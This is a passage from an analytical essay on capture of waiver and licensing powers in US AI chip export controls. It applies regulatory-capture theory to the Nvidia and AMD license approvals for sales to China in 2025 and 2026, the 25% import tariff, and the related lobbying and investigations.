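# Waiver and exemption powers in AI licensing and compute controls, and their capture by regulated interests

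## What a waiver power is and how it can be captured

A waiver is an official decision that a legal requirement will not apply in a given case or period, although the law stays in force. Many laws that restrict economic activity give someone the power to grant waivers, and so do the laws that now restrict artificial intelligence. Governments limit who may buy the specialized chips that train and run AI models (compute controls), and they have begun to require official permission for some of what AI companies do with the models (AI licensing). In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, has much of the discretion over chips. It works mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

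A waiver or exemption can open a market to one firm while the same rule still shuts out its competitors, so firms have good reason to cultivate whoever makes the decision. Capture means steering a public power toward the interests of those it regulates and away from its legal purpose. Officials can also use their power to grant or refuse relief to obtain money or favors from firms, which economists call rent extraction. Because the AI cases are few and recent, much of the evidence on how officials use such powers comes from American trade and immigration law, where waivers have been used for decades.

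### Five ways to relax a restriction

A legislature can allow exceptions to a restriction in several ways, and its choice determines whom a firm has to persuade and when.

| Form of relief | Who decides | On what standard | What the firm then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | An official whom the statute names | The finding the statute demands, often only that relief serves the national interest | Immunity while the waiver lasts |
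| Exemption | The legislature, or the agency that writes the rule | The text of the carve-out | A standing right, until someone amends the rule |
| License | A licensing agency such as BIS | The agency's stated review policy | Permission for a given transaction or activity |
| Exclusion | The agency that runs a tariff program | The program's criteria for a particular product | Relief from the tariff on that product |
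| Non-enforcement | Agency staff or prosecutors | Priorities and resources; usually no statutory test | Nothing binding |

Lobbying over an exemption mostly happens before the rule exists. A waiver power lets lobbying continue for as long as the power lasts, and shifts it from the legislature to the office that grants waivers.

Non-enforcement gives a firm much weaker legal protection than a waiver, though the two can look alike from outside. As Barron and Rakoff (2013) write in *In Defense of Big Waiver*, "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way." A company that breaks an unenforced rule remains liable until the limitation period runs out, and a new official may decide to enforce it. US courts generally refuse to review a single decision not to enforce, but they are more willing to review a general policy of non-enforcement because it comes close to suspending the law.

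A license is not formally a waiver, because the law provides for the agency to grant some licenses. But a license works much like a waiver when the agency applies a presumption of denial, a stated policy of refusing applications unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason. Each grant is then an exception to the usual result. Under case-by-case review, the agency judges each application on its own facts with no starting presumption, so there is no usual result to depart from and outsiders have less to measure a decision against.

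Waiver powers also vary widely in size. Barron and Rakoff use "little waiver" for powers that deal with unusual cases. For example, the Secretary of Agriculture may lift the inspection requirement for exported grain in an emergency, or in other circumstances that would not impair the purposes of the law. "Big waiver" lets an agency set aside a statute's central provisions. Their leading example is the Department of Education, which used its waiver authority to replace central requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act, the school-funding law of George W. Bush's presidency. They also imagine a "biggest waiver", which as far as they know Congress has never enacted. It would let an official waive any part of the statute, and other statutes too, without an application or a finding of fact, and attach conditions that appear nowhere in the law.

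Two features of a waiver power matter most for capture. The official can grant relief without finding any particular fact, and he can attach whatever conditions he chooses. Nobody can then show that he got the facts wrong, and his control over the conditions gives him something to trade. Often the statute's only requirement is a national-interest determination, meaning that the official must conclude that a waiver serves the country. This constrains him very little, since he can describe almost any large sale as good for the country.

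### The case for waivers and the case against

A legislature cannot foresee every case in which a rule will produce a bad result. Congress could not list every situation in which protecting an endangered species would obstruct national defense, so it wrote a security exemption into the Endangered Species Act and left the decision to the Secretary of Defense. Facts also change faster than statutes, particularly when Congress is too divided to amend them.

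Barron and Rakoff, both Harvard law professors, add a political argument that I think is the stronger part of their case.

Without a waiver clause, legislators might pass no restriction at all rather than a stricter one. Interests that fear the cost of a new rule will accept it more readily if they know they can object in another venue, and legislators of opposing parties can agree on a strict text when the executive keeps a way out. The statute also gives outsiders a baseline for judging what an official does. An official who must match the effectiveness of a framework Congress has spelled out has tighter instructions than one told only to be effective.

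Barron and Rakoff concede that Congress can take credit for a strict law it expects the executive to waive, then criticize the waiver. They also concede that lobbyists work on the wording of the waiver clause itself, and they are not surprised that No Child Left Behind lists requirements that nobody may waive. They judge these risks worth taking. But their examples from schools, health care and welfare mostly involve states that want relief from the conditions on federal money, and one state's waiver does little harm to its neighbor. The argument is less secure for chip makers, because they compete for the same customers and a waiver for one can hurt the others.

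In *Government by Waiver*, Epstein (2011), a law professor at New York University, treats the government as a monopolist because a firm cannot take its business to another regulator. Older law required the only stagecoach line in town to treat its customers alike, and he thinks the same norm should bind the state. In its strict form, the norm lets a provider waive a condition only for everybody or for nobody, so it cannot hurt its enemies without hurting its friends.

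Epstein's main example is the 1,040 one-year waivers that the Department of Health and Human Services had granted by early March 2011 for "mini-med" health plans, which offer very basic coverage. The recipients included PepsiCo, Foot Locker and many local chapters of the Teamsters union, and the plans covered more than 2 million people. He asks what happened to employers without the resources or connections to apply. He also doubts that courts can help, because judges overturn only "arbitrary and capricious" decisions and a drug company with several applications before the same agency will hesitate to sue over one of them.

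The questions are good, but a list of recipients without the refusals cannot show that connections made the difference. Epstein accepts that a complex society will always produce hard cases that call for exceptions. His main remedy is a much smaller state, which is little use to a legislature that has already decided to control a technology.

### How capture works

The standard account of why regulated firms tend to win comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

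Stigler estimated that US quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. Over roughly 200 million people, that is about $25 each, too little to justify studying oil policy or campaigning about it. But the quota could determine a refiner's profit for the year, so refiners learn the details while consumers don't. A few firms can also agree on what they want and share the cost of lobbying far more easily than millions of consumers can. The firms then provide support that politicians value, such as money, votes or later employment.

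Stigler also asked why the oil industry wanted quotas when $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive. He answered that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, and that industries prefer favors that keep rivals out.

By the same reasoning, a firm with a waiver may prefer to keep the restriction, because the rule still binds its competitors. Repeal would free them too, and competition would soon erode the firm's gain.

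Few scholars now hold the theory in its strongest form. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Sam Peltzman writes that it soon gave way to a view in which several interests compete and negotiate. He notes that industries often fight the creation of a rule and gain their influence afterward, over how officials run it. Officials grant waivers during this later stage. The theory's surviving claim is that officials will hear the industry's side, while any other interest has to organize before it counts.

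Economists have since studied how capture happens. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews this theoretical and empirical work and describes a three-tier model, usually consisting of a legislature, an agency and a firm. The agency can learn things about the firm that the legislature cannot see, and the firm can reward the agency for reporting them in the firm's favor. For a waiver, the hidden fact might be whether an applicant really has no other supplier. The review also covers revolving doors (movement of staff between agency and industry), coercive pressure, and lobbying that works by supplying information. This last kind of lobbying makes capture harder to measure, because a firm that wins by telling the official something true and relevant has not captured anyone. Some researchers have tried to separate that kind of persuasion from bargaining in studies of US tariff exclusions.

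*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that most claims of capture fall well short of the proof they need. One of its examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to take the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though writers have quoted it as proof ever since.

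Their own standard has three parts:

- The analyst must offer a model of the public interest that someone could show to be wrong.
- The analyst must show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
- The analyst must show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry benefited is not enough to prove capture, since every policy benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss admit that their test may miss real cases, but accept this because they consider false alarms far more common. The test's intent requirement is especially hard to meet for waivers. Applicants always intend to get relief, so the evidence must show that they also meant to move the decision away from the law's purpose.

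Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholesale replacement. A chip control with a leaky waiver clause could be a case of either. If the capture is weak, the sensible response is to repair the clause and keep the control.

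### When the official has the upper hand

Stigler called the state "a potential resource or threat" to every industry. Capture theory is about how industries use the state as a resource. The threat is the subject of rent extraction theory, which economists associate with Fred McChesney. In that theory, an official who can impose a cost can also charge for lifting it.

Epstein describes how this works in city planning. A local government requires a developer to rent some apartments below the market rate, then offers to waive the requirement if the developer pays for a school, a park or a train station. The developer nearly always agrees, because refusing means a delay that could end the project. Epstein says the Food and Drug Administration also gets drug companies to accept conditions that are not in the statute in exchange for early approval or relief from other requirements. The economist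 John Cochrane writes that using large discretionary regulation as a tool of political control is not capture.

Capture and extraction can look identical in the records, since in both a firm gives something and then receives a waiver. A useful test is to compare the firm's position with what it would have been without either the restriction or the waiver. The firm is better off under capture, usually because the rule still binds its rivals, and worse off under extraction, because it has paid an official only to get back to where it started. Mixed cases are likely, since a firm can resent the payment and still enjoy an advantage over competitors who did not pay. The two problems also need different remedies, because limits on lobbying do little about an official who makes the first approach.

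### Why temporary relief lasts, and why it spreads

Suppose an official grants a firm one year of relief. The firm signs contracts, hires people and perhaps builds a plant. When the year ends, refusing renewal would mean closing an existing operation, whose workers and customers will complain, while those who benefit from the restriction remain scattered. Renewal becomes the easy choice even if the statute treats expiry as the default. The mini-med waivers followed this pattern because letting them lapse would have put at risk coverage that people already relied on.

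Peltzman gives a more general reason, which is that groups put effort into learning how to deal with an arrangement, and any change makes that knowledge worthless. In 1970 and 1971 he served on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and rail. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against reform, while the railroads and shippers who stood to gain did not lobby actively for it. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, told the committee to drop the idea. Ford made the same reform a priority when he was president a few years later, after inflation and the cost of rescuing bankrupt railroads had made the old system expensive to keep. Peltzman's story concerns a whole regulatory regime, so applying it to a one-year waiver is an extrapolation, though the incentives look similar.

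Long life is weak evidence of capture by itself. A waiver may persist because the problem that justified it persists.

Waivers spread mainly because of rivalry between firms. In a 2010 column quoted by Future of Capitalism (2010), Epstein observed that when one firm seeks a waiver, its competitors often seek their own while trying to block the first. Once an official grants one waiver, the next applicant can point to that decision and ask how its own case differs. Each grant therefore makes the next refusal a little harder to explain. The legal pressure is modest, since by Epstein's own account regulators can usually find some distinction that satisfies a court. The commercial and political pressure is probably greater.

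By Stigler's logic, however, the first firm to get a waiver wants it to stay narrow, because it loses its advantage if every competitor gets the same relief. If relief does spread that far, what looks like gradual capture may be an official trying to treat like cases alike. Either way, the restriction may by then have little effect.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an agency receives 900 requests for waivers, 300 from companies that gave money to political campaigns and 600 from companies that did not. It approves 30% of the donors' requests and 15% of the others. A newspaper could fairly report that donors were twice as likely to get a waiver.

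Now sort the requests by whether they met the agency's published criteria.

| Invented figures | Requests | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors, criteria met | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Donors, criteria not met | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All donors | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Others, criteria met | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Others, criteria not met | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All others | 600 | 90 | 15% |

The gap between donors and other applicants has disappeared. Donors did better overall because two thirds of their requests met the criteria, compared with one sixth of other applicants' requests. Perhaps donors had better lawyers. That would raise Epstein's concern about firms without resources, but it would not show that anyone improperly influenced a decision.

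Suppose instead that only 100 of the donors' 300 requests met the criteria, and the agency approved 40 of those and 50 of the 200 that did not. The donors' overall approval rate is still 30%, but their unqualified requests succeed 25% of the time, compared with 10% for everyone else's, which is evidence of favoritism. If the criteria fairly stated the public interest, this evidence would satisfy much of the Carpenter and Moss standard, but an investigator would still need to show what the donors did to bring about the result and rule out that officials had solicited the money.

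Even if the gap in approval rates between donors and other applicants disappears once requests are sorted by whether they qualified, that does not rule out capture. Donors may have helped write the criteria. The officials who favored them may also have recorded which requests qualified, in which case the sorting reproduces the bias. The best evidence would come from someone outside the agency who judged the requests without knowing who had given money, together with dated records of meetings and payments.

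Few real programs publish enough to fill in such a table, but three questions still apply to any of them. Who gained, compared with the firms that officials refused, the firms that never applied and the public the restriction was meant to protect? How long did the relief last, compared with the term originally granted? Did it expand to more firms, goods or uses than the first decision covered?

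## Licenses for Nvidia and AMD chips sold to China

Since 2022 Nvidia and AMD, two American designers of AI chips, have needed licenses from BIS to sell their most powerful products to China. At first they had little hope of getting them. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved licenses for 879,868 chips, although Congress had not changed the law. President Trump had decided to permit the sales, and BIS had rewritten its licensing policy to match.

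### From presumption of denial to a 25% share

In 2022, the Biden administration ordered Nvidia to stop selling its advanced chips to China. Nvidia said in a company filing that the reason was the risk that the chips would reach military users, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. BIS then applied a presumption of denial to high-end AI chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

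After the 2022 controls barred the H100, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, for Chinese buyers. When new rules blocked the H800 in late 2023, it made the H20. Tom's Hardware estimates in *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* that the H100 can be 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as the H20 on the number formats common in AI.

In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the license requirement to Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. BIS can do this without publishing a rule, by notifying a company in an is-informed letter that it now needs a license. Nvidia said the government was worried that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia also said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported.

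Three months later the government reversed the policy. On July 15 Nvidia announced that it was applying again and that the government had assured it of approval, and AMD soon made a similar announcement. Nvidia had been unable to ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s, and AMD had warned of losses of up to $800 million. HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach* (2025) connects the reversal to a US-China framework agreement on trade.

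John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, had supported the April restriction and objected to its removal. He argued that officials should compare the H20 with the best chip China could make in quantity, and that the H20 was well ahead of it. He proposed a standard that would stay just above Chinese capability as that capability changed.

In August Trump said Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in exchange for approvals. The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*, relaying a Reuters report, describes thousands of stalled applications at BIS, which had lost staff and was nearly paralyzed. Despite the White House's assurance, the bureau had not yet issued any H20 licenses. By early December AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said the company had licenses and was ready to pay the 15%.

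On December 3, 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump and several Republican senators in Washington and argued that restrictions on Nvidia would only help Chinese competitors such as Huawei. The same day, Bloomberg reported that Congress would drop limits on Nvidia's and AMD's exports from the annual defense bill, and called this a win for Nvidia's lobbying. The next day, six senators introduced a bill to block sales to China of chips more powerful than those already allowed for at least 30 months. *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) describes all these events.

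On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the government. Trump said the sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Within five months, the relief had widened from a chip Nvidia had weakened for China to one it sold in the United States.

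### The conditions in the January 2026 rule

BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. For exports from the United States to customers in China and Macau, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter meets these conditions:

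- The chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (Total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.) BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify.
- Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received of the same chip for use in the United States. BIS measures both sides in total processing performance.
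- The exporter must certify, with data, that the sales will not delay any existing or new US order, and that they will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve US users with similar or better chips.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test each shipment on US territory before it leaves. The lab may test a sample, and it may have no financial stake in any party to the sale.
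- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and must describe how the buyer screens its own customers. It must also list any customers from China, Russia and five other countries who will use the chips remotely.

The 50% cap is looser than it may sound because it counts all US deliveries from the chip's first sale to the date of the application. If a company had delivered 2 million units of a chip to US customers by that date, it could seek approval for up to 1 million for China in total, even if its US sales of that chip had stopped. The allowance therefore never shrinks, and it is largest for chips that have sold well for years.

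Most of the other conditions depend on what the exporter certifies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises routine checks by "any methods it deems appropriate" but does not say what those methods are. The laboratory confirms that a chip is as fast as the exporter claims but learns nothing about the buyer, even though BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that testing would verify "performance and security". The military condition uses the Commerce Department's own definitions and lists, so being on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies does not automatically disqualify a buyer.

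BIS keeps nearly all of its discretion, because an exporter that meets every condition gets only a case-by-case review and can still be refused. Outsiders had no chance to comment on the terms in advance, because ECRA exempts such rules from the usual notice-and-comment process. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of success.

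According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. This prevents Nvidia from designing another chip just under the ceiling. It also excludes later chips from smaller competitors of Nvidia and AMD, which is the kind of barrier one would look for under Stigler's theory. But nobody has produced evidence that either company asked for the requirement.

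Members of both parties objected. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. A week later his committee voted 42–2 for his bill on chip exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

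### An import tariff that works as an export fee

The BIS rule does not mention a payment. The government collects its 25% through an import tariff, which Trump proclaimed on January 14, the day before the export rule took effect. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), is based on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

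Factories abroad make nearly all of these chips, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere other than the United States. The exporter of an H200 must therefore bring it into the country, where the laboratory has to test it anyway, and pay the 25% duty at the border before sending it to China. The duty on a chip with a declared value of $20,000 would be $5,000. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

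The tariff does not apply to chips for any of these uses:

- data centers in the United States
- repairs or replacements in the United States
- research and development in the United States
- startups
- consumer applications outside data centers, such as gaming and personal computers
- civil industrial applications outside data centers, such as factory robots
- the US public sector

The Secretary of Commerce may exempt any other use that he determines will strengthen the US technology supply chain or domestic manufacturing of products that contain semiconductors. He may consider any factors he finds relevant. This standard is almost as loose as a national interest test, but most domestic buyers have little reason to ask for relief because the existing exemptions already cover them.

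With these uses excluded, the duty falls mostly on chips bound for China. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and supports it by noting that the tariff covers only two narrow bands of performance, for which the White House gave the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The export rule covers everything below its ceiling, so a slower chip could qualify for case-by-case review and owe no tariff.

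Pillsbury also points out that importers might avoid the duty by bringing chips in for testing under a temporary bond, which exempts goods that are re-exported within a set time. The proclamation bars drawback but does not clearly rule out this exemption.

The legal objection to a direct charge helps explain the arrangement. ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering an export license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The August 2025 deal, under which Nvidia and AMD would pay 15% in exchange for approvals, closely resembled a license fee. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress examine whether the government has authority to take proceeds from licensed sales. It also reports former officials' concern that the United States was trading security decisions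 for revenue or concessions.

The government can answer that the tariff falls on imports, under a different statute, whether or not BIS later grants a license. That argument is stronger than any available for the 15% deal. But one measure forces the chips through the United States, and the other exempts nearly every chip that stays there, so a judge who looked at their combined effect could well call the tariff a charge for exporting.

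### What BIS approved

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed who had received licenses. ECRA normally keeps applications confidential, but the committee may publish them if it finds that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), called the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. Figures on licenses to supply Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC had come out in 2021. Two senior Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, had demanded H200 license records from BIS eleven months before the 2026 release.

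Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China since December 2025. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 of them. The largest known approvals were for sales to well-known Chinese technology companies (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026; Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, 2026).

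| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list at approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | About 150,000 | Not one of the four firms the committee identified |
| Didi | 99,780 | Not one of the four firms the committee identified |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | No, added in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | No, added in June 2026 |
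| BYD | 4,000 | No, added in June 2026 |

The Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies includes Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. BIS approved 272,000 chips for these four firms, or 31% of the total. This headline figure combines approvals made before and after the Pentagon listed the firms. The Pentagon had listed Tencent more than a year before BIS approved its 150,000 chips. It added the other three only after BIS had approved their 122,000 chips. BIS had some warning, because the Pentagon had briefly listed all three in February 2026 before withdrawing that list.

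Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share going to listed firms "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risk, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Commerce replied that its rule imposes significant security requirements on anyone who wants case-by-case review. Tencent's is the hardest approval to reconcile with that reply. Commerce may have had reasons to disagree with the Pentagon about Tencent, but it has not published them.

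The committee also says that Nvidia's applications named "possible chip-smuggling fronts". J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) identifies three firms discussed in the documents: Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres Systems. *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, recounts that *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at the addresses of the first two. It also quotes the committee's finding that every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". No court has found that any of these companies smuggled chips, but the uniform rating suggests that the applicants' own assessments did little to separate safe buyers from risky ones.

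The remaining 2,564,292 chips cover every request that BIS had not approved by May 11, whatever its status. BIS had not refused all of those requests, so the totals do not show a refusal rate of 74%.

The total requested may also count some demand twice. Nvidia applied on December 19, 2025, to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, yet Business Today reports that Tencent eventually got everything it requested. Both can be true if Nvidia replaced the first application with a smaller one, in which case the total overstates what buyers wanted.

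BIS held volumes down. Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and got 75,000. The figure was also 75,000 for ByteDance, Didi and Tencent, which suggests that officials set a ceiling for each buyer and supplier. The published rule contains no such ceiling. If one existed, officials set it out of public view and could have raised it the same way.

Few of the approved chips had shipped by the time of the tally, which listed them as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Shipments then increased, and in the three months to October Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China, about 2.2% of its data center revenue. By November it had told investors that it had halted all such shipments, including licensed ones.

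### Evidence of Nvidia's influence

Nvidia lobbied for these decisions. Huang argued his case to the president in person, and five days later the president announced the H200 sales. The limits that Nvidia opposed were dropped from the defense bill. Nvidia therefore had access and got a favorable result, but this doesn't prove that the access caused the result, since Trump had already reversed the H20 restriction in July and had his own stated reasons for selling.

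Senator Warren made a broader accusation in her opening statement on December 3, 2026, when Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. She said that Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million toward Trump's ballroom. She also said that Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, and that the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick evidently held some too (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

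Financial records could confirm or disprove each payment and holding, but they could not by themselves prove that anyone exchanged money for a license. Warren asked whether this had happened rather than asserting it. She also said that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. If she was referring to the committee's records, she overstated what they show, because they cover approvals rather than sales and include AMD's chips too. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott, promised a search for facts and "not a witch hunt", and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its relevant records.

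According to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel told more than a dozen officials working on the H200 license terms in January 2026 that he had met with Trump and Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast." The article, a repost, gives no source for the remark. If the account is accurate, a regulated company's lawyer invoked the president while officials were writing the rules for that company, when nobody else had a formal chance to comment. That would show pressure for speed, but the article does not identify any license condition that changed as a result. Nvidia says the review and licensing process took more than half a year.

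The general counsel also appears in accounts of the inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that US investigators suspect of routing Nvidia chips to China. The case concerns enforcement rather than licensing, but a stalled inquiry can benefit a company as much as a license can. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects the reporting and notes which parts rely on unnamed sources.

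According to official statements, the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, and investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list the following month. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement on November 17, 2026, that Justice was leading a criminal investigation. Neither department has announced charges.

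Unnamed officials described what happened in between. One told the *New York Times* that the general counsel emailed BIS staff in August 2025, saying Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet him and forwarded the emails. Hours later Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, according to unnamed sources, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request and the case moved there.

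Critics describe the same events more harshly. Freedom Bunker says the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer reached out, and Warren told the Senate hearing that Commerce had reportedly "muzzled" the investigators. Commerce denies any impropriety and says, in Kessler's phrase, that it acted "strictly by the book". The detailed account only partly supports the critics. In it, Nvidia tried to gain access to an investigation of its customer, staff refused, and prosecutors requested the transfer. Kessler's alleged permission is the troubling part, because it would mean that an official who also decides on Nvidia's licenses helped the company approach investigators. Singapore's government gives a further reason for doubt, saying it asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received little.

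Congress took up the case in November 2026 after reports that Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The relationship matters to the inquiry only because it could have given Huang a personal interest in how Nvidia treated a customer under investigation. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12 but was back in the job by the time he testified. Warren said Trump had personally intervened with Nvidia's board to have him reinstated.

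### Capture and its rivals

The Carpenter and Moss test starts from a model of the public interest. ECRA provides one by making it US policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. Moolenaar's proposal to stay just ahead of Chinese capability is easier to test. By either standard, the move from the H20 to the H200 was a shift in the industry's favor, and the Tencent approval is the strongest sign that it went too far. The evidence that the industry caused the shift is much weaker, partly because three other explanations fit many of the same facts.

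Presidential trade policy explains the timing of the H20 reversal better than lobbying does. Nvidia had as much reason to lobby in April as in July, but the framework agreement with China was new. The H200 decision also followed an easing of relations between the two governments in late October 2025. AMD received the same relief as Nvidia at each step, which fits this explanation. However, trade policy does little to explain why the government chose this particular concession or these terms. The president may well have chosen the concession because Nvidia's chief executive had persistently asked for it.

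Rent extraction fits the H20 episode closely. Nvidia sold the chip lawfully until the government imposed a license requirement. Four months later, Nvidia had promised the government 15% of the revenue in exchange for approvals. This left Nvidia worse off than it had been in March, which distinguishes extraction from capture. Officials had obtained the promise by using their power to grant relief, although the money was to go to the government rather than to any official.

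BIS had barred the H200 from China altogether, so being allowed to sell it there, even with a 25% charge, left Nvidia better off than it had been the week before. Nvidia was still worse off than it would have been without chip controls, because it sold fewer chips and owed a duty on them. The restriction also did not protect Nvidia from its main rivals in China, which are Chinese companies. Nvidia wanted the rule gone, unlike the firm in Stigler's theory, which wants to keep the rule and be the only one exempt from it. Capture here would mean that an industry had weakened a control it disliked, which is common and simpler than what Stigler described.

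Officials offer a third explanation, that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Kessler said that permitting the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that the administration also argued the chips were generations behind the latest ones. Chinese engineers who build on Nvidia's software have a reason to keep buying its hardware, and every sale Nvidia loses may help finance Huawei. If officials believed this, their decision was not capture, whether Nvidia persuaded them or they already agreed.

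Beijing's reluctance to become dependent on American chips weakens this argument. In January 2026 it reportedly told several Chinese companies that it would not approve H200 imports except for special purposes such as academic research (Covington, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted on the day BIS announced the rule that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had said China was rejecting the chip. US officials went ahead anyway. The volume limits also fit the argument poorly, because a small ration of chips will not make China dependent but can still relieve a shortage while Chinese manufacturers catch up.

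The volume that BIS withheld is good evidence against a strong version of capture, since an agency that simply served Nvidia would not have cut Alibaba's request by more than 90%. But 879,868 approvals is a large concession compared with the policy before December 2025, under which BIS would have presumed against all of these sales. The cuts may also overstate BIS's restraint, because a company that expects a cut can ask for more than it needs.

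Nvidia stopped shipping after the approvals, so its decision is not evidence of why officials granted them. Nvidia's brief statement gave no reason for the halt. Beijing's resistance and American conditions both help explain the slow start in the first half of 2026. The halt affects the size of the gain, which was $2.4 billion in the best quarter on record and will stay small unless shipments resume.

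Trade policy and rent extraction together explain most of the public record without relying on any disputed conversation. Capture is most plausible in the details, such as the ceiling that admits the H200 and the restriction to chips already on sale, because officials settled those without public comment while a lawyer for Nvidia was reportedly in touch with them. Dated drafts of the rule and the other agencies' views on the Tencent application would help settle the matter, but the licensing data contain neither.

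The January rule has no end date, so the relief could easily outlast the controversy. Commerce tightened a related control in November 2026 by cutting off Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips abroad, but Nvidia could still resume shipping chips to China without approval from Congress.

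## Exemptions for Gulf buyers, US cloud companies and recommender systems

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may still be able to rent them from a data center in Malaysia, so US controls on AI chips have to apply well beyond China. Officials have relied heavily on exemptions in the rules for buyers in other countries. They changed their approach several times between January 2025 and November 2026, and the favored buyers changed too.

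### The AI Diffusion Rule and its exceptions

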